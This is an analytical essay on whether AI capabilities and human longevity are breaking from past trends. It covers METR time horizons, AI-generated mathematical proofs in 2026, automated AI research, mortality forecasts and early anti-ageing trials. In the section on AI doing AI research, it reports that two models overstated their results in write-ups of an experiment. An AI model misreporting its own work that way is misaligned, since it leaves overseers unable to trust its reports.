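Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and some appeared quite suddenly. This can happen even when a model improves gradually, because small gains in accuracy at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task in 0.6 per cent of attempts (0.95^100). At 99 per cent per step it completes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 90 per cent.

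In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did far better than chance. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the jump came from how answers were scored. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly with model size.

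Their reply is an argument against a break in the rate of progress, but not against a break in its consequences. A shopkeeper who needs the right total can't use one that is nearly right, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the shopkeeper.

A model that is 95 per cent reliable at each step of a task has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake. At 99 per cent the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task a model can manage roughly doubles each time. Models can manage longer tasks in practice than these figures imply, because they can sometimes notice a mistake and go back.

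### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures this length by how long people take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records their times. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take professionals five hours, which models usually finish several times faster.

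| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours | at the limit of what the tasks can measure |

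In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. This falling doubling time is a break in the rate of progress, and forecasters who relied on the older trend underestimated the horizon's growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March it was already 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

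Some of the speed-up may come from how progress is measured. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it was testing mostly the same models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which would make progress look faster in those years. But the easy stretch cannot explain why the horizon still doubled about every 16 weeks between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, since both models are beyond it.

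The newest time horizon estimates are the least certain. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the leap to Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit on its horizon. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, so the pace of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

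Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin calls them contrived in *Against the METR graph*, because a computer scores the answers, nobody else is involved and mistakes have minor consequences. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. The trend is similar at 80 per cent success, although the time horizons are much shorter, so his objection applies more to estimates of how capable the models are than to estimates of how fast they improve.

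Internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support Witkin's objection. In October 2026, the company's agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore completed just under half of the real tasks lasting two to four hours, months after a model had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is widening. Even so, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at March's 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

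METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker wherever a task needed judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

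A clearer candidate for a jump is models' ability to work things out without writing down their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had forecast that the time horizon for tasks done this way would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their later paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, already puts OpenAI's new model at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but even the lower limit on the estimate, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. OpenAI's launch page for the model quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how models handle unfamiliar puzzles, calling it a "meaningful step change". OpenAI chose that quote, but the missed forecast is independent evidence of a jump in this one ability.

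### Combined indices

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. As scores approach the ceiling, their growth slows even if models are still improving. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests.

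The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. In December 2025, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before. This is an acceleration, but its size depends on the scale, as it would with chess ratings.

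Meanwhile, the individual steps have become smaller. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and models have typically held it for about seven weeks. More frequent releases make the record look smoother even when the pace is rising, because improvements have less time to accumulate between models.

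The most recent evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

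The scores include the company's unreleased models, which make a large difference to the trend. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models can argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. With the internal models added, the points follow a steeper line, which looks like an acceleration rather than a single jump.

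### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The hardest results to fit into a smooth trend are the mathematical proofs that AI produced between October and December 2026.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once when each involves up to three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Human researchers had reduced this to 1.618^n by 1985, 1.333^n by 1999 and 1.307^n by 2019. Under the hypothesis, the base could never fall to 1. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, which is fewer than c^n for any fixed c above 1 once n is large enough. At the pace of 1999 to 2019, researchers would have needed more than two centuries to bring the base down to 1. AI Impacts, which searched history for sudden jumps in technology, would easily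 count the new algorithm as one.

Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified the argument. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) records that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central idea on 16 October with no human input. Two companies' systems solved the problem at nearly the same time, which suggests that leading models in general had become able to solve it and that neither company was merely lucky.

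In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that certain zeros of a function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one straight line. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines, too many for any person to check by reading, to 76,000.

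On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule for moving vectors around, like a matrix but often in infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero or the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result. A five-page paper signed by Claude constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

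Makrehchi (2025) proposed in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI is developing like earlier technologies if simple scaling models continue to predict its performance, whereas abrupt failures of prediction across several fields would favour a break. The direction of progress was predictable from earlier trends. Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and models from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. But the Olympiad sets school pupils six problems over nine hours, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved only 16 months after those gold medals. METR's trend did not predict this either. Doubling every 89 days from 16 hours in the spring, the time horizon would have been about 70 hours in November, which is less than two working weeks, while mathematicians had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for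 167 years.

Defenders of continuity can reasonably reply that models could improve at a steady pace and still solve several old problems within weeks of one another. The time horizon is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, but a laboratory needs to solve a famous problem only once, and a proof checker can identify one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. A thousand attempts then have about a 1 per cent chance of producing a proof. If the chance per attempt rises to one in 1,000, the same number of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance. A list of solved problems also omits the problems that the same models failed to solve.

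This account is plausible, but nobody knew the chances in advance, so it explains the timing only in hindsight. It also covers only work that a computer can check. The proofs are good evidence of a break in how fast mathematicians' oldest problems get solved, but weaker evidence of a break in how fast the models improved.

### Can AI do AI research?

The growth models in an earlier section depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, so the current strength of that feedback matters more than the slope of any single trend. Experiments in which AI does the research alone have mostly found this feedback weak.

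In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

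Sayash Kapoor's field has produced a similar test of whole research projects.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers behind the original projects judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents evidently did not fail for lack of engineering ability. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI, afterwards told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

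METR has also compared what humans and AI achieve for the same money, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. The comparison used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that a further 1 per cent reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave each of six AI models a highly optimised version to start from and up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Above a budget of about $3,300, human researchers were better value than any of the models.

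These results seem to conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up there to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But AI can speed up research without being able to direct it. If agents take over enough of the routine work, the people who choose the experiments can run more of them. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The models that METR studied at Anthropic were also newer than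 those in the experiments.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a further objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR excluded training compute, but that does not fully answer the objection, because a company can also spend computing power on experiments.

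Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If so, most of the extra work did not lead to faster progress, since the models improved only about twice as fast. But the estimate may be too high. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be as bad at judging their own speed.

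The feedback loop has therefore begun to operate, though people still take part in it. This is a change from November 2025, when El Louadi could write that every major advance in model design had come from humans. AI has not yet reached the loop I. J. Good imagined, in which each machine designs the next.

### From ability to effect

The three capability measures cannot show whether AI's consequences have broken from past trends, because a model's score does not depend on whether anybody uses the model. Software is a good place to look for such a break, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

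The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion to releases.

To turn code into a finished product, somebody also has to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, these other tasks become the bottleneck. Some of the extra code may also have had little value. The 30 per cent figure could understate or overstate the benefit, because a minor update and a program that transforms an industry each count as one release.

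The gap between 180 and 30 per cent could close quickly if agents also learn to do the checking, or persist because customers have only so much use for new software. The autumn's mathematical results have had even less time to affect anyone outside research. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned a basic assumption of computer science, but it concerns how running time grows as problems become very large, and it did not immediately speed up the programs that businesses use to solve ordinary scheduling problems.

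## Evidence from mortality statistics and trials against ageing

Swedish records of deaths go back to 1751, so researchers can follow human lifespans over a far longer period than they can follow AI. Life expectancy improved little in the first ninety years. It rose and fell with famines, wars and epidemics and generally stayed below 40. Around 1840 it began to climb in the healthiest countries. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, followed the highest national life expectancy from 46 years for Swedish women in 1840 to more than 87 for Japanese women in 2016. This maximum rose by almost two and a half years per decade, or about six hours a day.

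Record life expectancy has risen by about the same amount each decade, without accelerating as computing has. At that pace it would reach 108 in 2100 and would not pass 122, the age Jeanne Calment reached, until the 2150s. Radical life extension any sooner would require faster gains.

### Sparing the young, then the old

The single trend line in life expectancy had two different causes. Before 1950, life expectancy rose mainly because fewer infants, children and young adults died, while older people gained very little. Since then, most of the gains have come from lower mortality after 65, and especially after 80. A Swedish woman of 85 had a 17 per cent chance of dying within the year in 1950 and a 7 per cent chance in 2018. In France, a woman of 70 in 2016 had the same risk of dying as a woman of 59 fifty years earlier.

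Even very old people can benefit quickly when conditions improve. Before German reunification, people over 65 died at higher rates in the East than in the West. Vaupel and colleagues note that this gap soon disappeared after 1990, although these East Germans had already spent most of their lives under the old conditions.

Kurzweil claimed that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Mortality is a better example of this than many of the milestones on his chart, because lower mortality at older ages replaced lower infant mortality as the main source of gains in life expectancy. But the second source is weaker than the first, since preventing a death in old age adds fewer years of life than preventing one in infancy. The gains available from saving infants have also shrunk. If 100 of every 1,000 newborns die in infancy and the others live to 65 on average, saving all 100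 adds six and a half years to life expectancy at birth. If only 3 in 1,000 die and the others live to 83, saving all three adds three months.

Old people have fewer years left to gain. Their risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent a year, so it doubles roughly every seven years. A treatment that permanently halved everyone's risk would give an 80-year-old the risk a 73-year-old has now. That would be the greatest medical advance in decades and would add about seven years to the average life.

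### The forecast for people already born

The figures so far are for period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced the death rates of a single year at every age. But a girl born in Japan in 2016 will face the death rates of 2096 when she is 80. Cohort life expectancy is the average for people born in the same year, based on the death rates they actually face. It is the better measure of how long people live, but demographers can complete it only when most of the group have died.

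*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries with low mortality. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest cohort life expectancy in any of these countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

Andrade and colleagues took the deaths recorded so far among people born between 1939 and 2000 and forecast the rest using six methods. Four methods forecast death rates for future calendar years and then pick out the rates that each birth group will meet, while the other two forecast the birth groups directly. In all six forecasts, the gain in life expectancy slows to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37 to 52 per cent less than before, and no group reaches a life expectancy of 100.

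Most of the slowdown has already happened. The figures below show how much each age range adds to Swiss life expectancy, in years per birth year. The last column shows the result if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

| Age at which deaths fell | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Born 1939–2000, future gains doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
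| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Ages under 20 account for 70 per cent of the slowdown. Everyone in the study had already turned 20, so this part is already recorded and no future treatment can change it. Doubling the later gains raises the total only to 0.32 years, well short of the old pace.

The forecasts of old-age deaths are less secure. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known, and some of the forecasts were too low. The long-established Lee–Carter method was too low by 2.4 years on average. Its forecast for the next twenty birth years is only 3.0 years below the straight line, so an error of that kind could explain most of the gap. Another method, CP-splines, missed by only 0.4 years and still forecasts a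 gap of 2.8 years. The slowdown is probably real, but its size depends on which method is right.

Andrade and colleagues found no break in death rates. The forecasts for Sweden continue the old trends fairly smoothly in every age group, but life expectancy rises more slowly because there are hardly any deaths left to prevent at the ages where preventing one adds the most years. Steady trends therefore produce a slowdown here, whereas in the equations for AI research an unchanging process can end in a sudden acceleration.

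### The dispute over a limit

The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that human life expectancy is approaching a limit. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy there had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. The paper concluded that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, according to a summary in the German sports-medicine magazine sportärztezeitung.

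Vaupel and colleagues, by contrast, had calculated that if life expectancy kept rising by two years per decade, half of the French children born in 2015 would reach 105 and half of the Japanese children would reach 108. Both groups rely on national death records, and a gain of six and a half years in three decades is slightly more than the two years per decade that Vaupel and colleagues assumed. The groups disagree about what to project into the future. Vaupel and colleagues extended the rise in life expectancy, while Olshansky and colleagues gave more weight to how the gains had shrunk during those three decades.

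Olshansky's conclusion that radical life extension is implausible this century also depends on medicine being unable to slow ageing itself, so someone who believes in rejuvenation treatments could accept every figure in the paper.

If a biological ceiling were causing the slowdown, the longest-lived people should slow down first. In Western Europe the reverse has happened. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions in 13 countries, with about 400 million inhabitants, between 1992 and 2019. They ranked the regions by life expectancy and compared the top and bottom tenths:

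| Days of life expectancy gained per year | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Men, top tenth of regions | 90 | 77 |
| Men, bottom tenth | 129 | 59 |
| Women, top tenth | 60 | 44 |
| Women, bottom tenth | 94 | 39 |

Life expectancy in the leading regions, mostly in northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain, was still rising in the 2010s, although more slowly than in the 1990s, especially among women. In the regions at the bottom, gains slowed by more than half. Much of the slowdown was at ages 55 to 74. Among women of that age, the risk of dying fell by 2.1 per cent a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7 per cent a year in the 2010s.

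The regions in the leading tenth change over time, which weakens the comparison. Regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed, and others have overtaken them. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, possibly in part because well-paid people moved there. Even so, some regions are still setting new records.

*Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) examines why gains in life expectancy slowed. After 2011, deaths from heart disease and stroke fell more slowly than before, while obesity kept rising. In England the yearly gain in life expectancy dropped from 0.25 years to 0.07, while in Norway it rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. Norwegians live longer than the English and should have been nearer to any biological limit, so the difference is more likely to come from diet, smoking and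 health care.

Progress has also paused and resumed before. In the 1960s, when medicine had brought infectious disease under control in rich countries, many experts believed that little further progress was possible. Deaths from heart disease and stroke then fell for decades, partly because of drugs that lower blood pressure. Bonnet and colleagues call this the cardiovascular revolution and think that better prevention and treatment of cancer and dementia could have a similar effect. They may be right, but one unexpected improvement is weak evidence that another will follow. The main lesson of this episode is that nobody could have predicted the cause of the next gains from the death records of 1965.

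### The oldest people

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise for a long time without anybody setting a record for age, and Calment's record has stood since 1997. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, pointed out that life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while the maximum lifespan did not change.

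Demographers disagree about how surprising that is. Vaupel and colleagues cite one estimate that the record had only a 20 per cent chance of being broken in its first twenty years, and another of 75 per cent. An earlier record lasted 52 years. Fortune (2023) reported that David McCarthy and Po-Lin Wang studied people aged 50 to 100 in 19 countries and found no sign that lifespans were approaching a maximum.

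The risk of death seems to stop rising at the most advanced ages. Vaupel and colleagues report that it levels off at about 50 per cent a year among Italians past 105 and among people past 110 in several countries. If this plateau holds, there is no fixed limit to the human lifespan, but a life of 150 years remains extremely unlikely. A person of 110 would have to survive forty more years at those odds, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion.

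### What would have to change

The gains in old age have so far lowered the risk of death without slowing its rise with age. In Vaupel and colleagues' American figures for 1950, a woman of 85 had a 14 per cent chance of dying within the year and a woman of 95 had a 31 per cent chance, 2.2 times as high. By 2017 the chances had fallen to 7 and 22 per cent, but the older woman's risk was now 3.1 times the younger one's. One possible reason is that medicine now keeps frailer people alive until 85.

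Lowering the risk of dying and slowing its rise with age have very different effects on lifespan. Among people aged 40 whose risk of dying is one in a thousand this year and rises by 10 per cent with each year of age, half live past 84. If medicine halves their risk at every age, half live past 91. If it leaves the risk at 40 unchanged but slows the rise to 5 per cent a year, half live past 113.

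Medicine could also lower the risk of death faster and faster. De Grey's actuarial escape velocity requires death rates to fall by about 10 per cent a year. In the regions Bonnet and colleagues studied, the risk of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by about 1.5 per cent a year, with no clear acceleration over three decades.

Radical life extension would thus need a new cause, as different from blood-pressure drugs as those were from clean water. The past trend came from sparing the young and then from postponing particular diseases of the old, so it is no basis for predicting such a cause. Nor is it a basis for ruling one out, since a treatment that slowed ageing would change the conditions that produced the trend. Defenders of the continuity view can fairly say that medicine has replaced one source of progress with another before, but the next source would have to slow ageing itself,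 which the earlier ones never did.

### Animals that live longer

Researchers have slowed ageing in animals, with one of the first great successes in worms. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene in the insulin-response pathway can nearly double a worm's life. Blagosklonny (2021) adds in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that restricted diets, altered genes and the drug rapamycin all raise both the average and maximum lifespan of animals because they postpone the diseases of old age together.

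The gains in mice are smaller. In 2024 Andrea Di Francesco and colleagues published an experiment with 960 female mice on different diets. Those that ate 40 per cent less than normal lived for a median of about 34 months, compared with 25 for those that ate as much as they liked. Taking the drug rapamycin is easier than dieting for life, and it works even when started late in life. David Harrison and colleagues reported in 2009 that when mice began taking it at 600 days old, roughly the equivalent of 60 for a person, the age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. In 2025 another team combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and lengthened mouse lives by about 30 per cent, more than either drug did alone.

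There is little reason to expect a 30 per cent gain to carry over to people. It would raise a life expectancy of 84 to 109, and if the longest lives lengthened in proportion, a life as long as Calment's would reach 159 years. Even the restricted diet has given mixed results in monkeys, whose biology is much closer to ours. It lengthened the lives of macaques in a Wisconsin experiment, but a parallel experiment at the US National Institute on Aging found no clear benefit, possibly because its comparison animals also ate sensibly. Nobody has yet run a trial large enough to show whether any of these treatments lengthens human life.

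Headline figures for life extension in old animals need careful reading because they may measure only the life remaining after treatment. In 2024 Carolina Macip and colleagues used gene therapy to rejuvenate the cells of 124-week-old mice, doubling the animals' remaining life, which would otherwise have been about nine weeks. This increased their total lifespan by about 7 per cent.

### ER-100 and partial reprogramming

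The three genes given to Macip's mice are now being tested in a human trial. Every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a nerve cell and a skin cell use different parts of it. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, known as the epigenome, help to control which genes are active, and they change with age. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, thinks that ageing is largely a loss of the information in these marks and that cells can recover it.

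If Sinclair is right, one treatment might reverse many kinds of decline at once. If ageing is an accumulation of damage, as de Grey argues, each kind of damage would need a separate repair. Progress could therefore be much more sudden under Sinclair's theory than under de Grey's.

In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. This makes the cell young but also erases its identity, so it can no longer do its job in a tissue such as the retina. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on a few of the genes for a limited time, so that the cell becomes younger but remains the same type. They usually leave out the fourth gene, c-MYC, because it is linked to cancer.

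In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory and colleagues used the other three genes, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice. They also restored sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. Sinclair's company, Life Biosciences (2026), developed this into a treatment called ER-100, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for human trials in January. In June the company announced that it had treated the first participant.

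A doctor injects the eye once with a disabled virus that carries the three genes into the nerve cells of the retina. The genes stay inactive until the patient starts eight weeks of daily doxycycline, a common antibiotic. If something goes wrong, the patient can stop the antibiotic and the genes will switch off. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported that the company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later some with NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* puts the expected total at 18.

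The trial's main purpose is to test safety. In October Life Biosciences published results for the first three participants, all with glaucoma, at the end of their eight weeks. None had a serious side effect, and the independent safety-monitoring board recommended tripling the dose. Two also did better on a standard test of their field of vision. At 28 per cent or more of the points tested, they could detect a light at least 2.5 times dimmer than before.

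These are good first results, but they prove very little. Finding no serious side effects in three people is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 63 per cent. Eight weeks is also much too short to rule out cancer, the danger that most worries researchers in this field. The improved vision may not be due to the treatment, because the trial has no comparison group, everyone involved knew who was getting the treatment, and people often do better at this test with practice.

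If the treatment restores a nerve that doctors had considered permanently lost, that would be a qualitative break with past medicine. But it would have almost no effect on how long the patients live, because their hearts and lungs would be as old as before. Life Biosciences chose the eye partly because harm there is less likely to be fatal, and Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, its chief scientific officer, told Ledford that the company is not trying to rejuvenate the whole body at this stage. Reaching every organ would require far more virus, and one dose would have to suit many types of cell, which lose their identity at different rates.

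### Rentosertib and the ageing clocks

A company that wants to sell a drug against ageing can't wait forty years to see how long its patients live. Many researchers therefore use ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from a blood sample or other measurements. In a simple clock based on proteins, the estimate is a weighted sum:

estimated age = b0 + b1·p1 + b2·p2 + … + bn·pn

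Each p is the level of one protein in the blood. A computer chooses the weights, b, so that the estimates come as close as possible to the true ages of thousands of people. Other clocks use weights chosen to predict the risk of death. Both types are informative, since people whose estimated age is above their true age tend to fall ill and die sooner.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (September 2026) reports results from six such clocks. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. It blocks TNIK, an enzyme that helps activate the cells that produce scar tissue. Insilico used AI to choose TNIK as a target and to design the molecule, and went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months.

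The blood samples came from an earlier trial in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. Of the 71 patients, 42 agreed to have their blood proteins analysed, about ten in each group.

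The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reported that all six clocks gave younger readings for treated patients. The effect was greatest after four weeks in the group that took 30 milligrams twice a day. On the clocks that estimate age, those patients appeared 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, found the agreement between the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, because different groups had built the clocks from different data.

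The agreement makes it unlikely that a fault in one clock produced the result. But all six clocks analysed the same blood from the same 42 people, so any other change in that blood could have affected all of them. The disease is one obvious candidate, because pulmonary fibrosis, like ageing, causes inflammation. A drug that helped only the lungs could therefore still make a patient's blood look younger. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish slower ageing from the effects of treating the lungs. The clocks moved most in one group, while the reported gain in lung capacity came from another. That could mean that the drug does something beyond the lungs, but chance is also a serious possibility with ten patients per group.

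Even if the drug did change the proteins directly, its effect on lifespan would remain unknown. A clock based on the greyness of people's hair would estimate age quite well, but dyeing their hair would lower the estimate by decades without extending their life. The weights in the formula describe how proteins vary with age in people who have not taken the drug. We cannot tell from them which proteins cause decline, which result from it, and which the body produces to defend itself.

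Doctors have wrongly assumed before that a treatment that improves a predictor of death will also save lives. In the 1980s they knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the beats as expected, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on the placebo.

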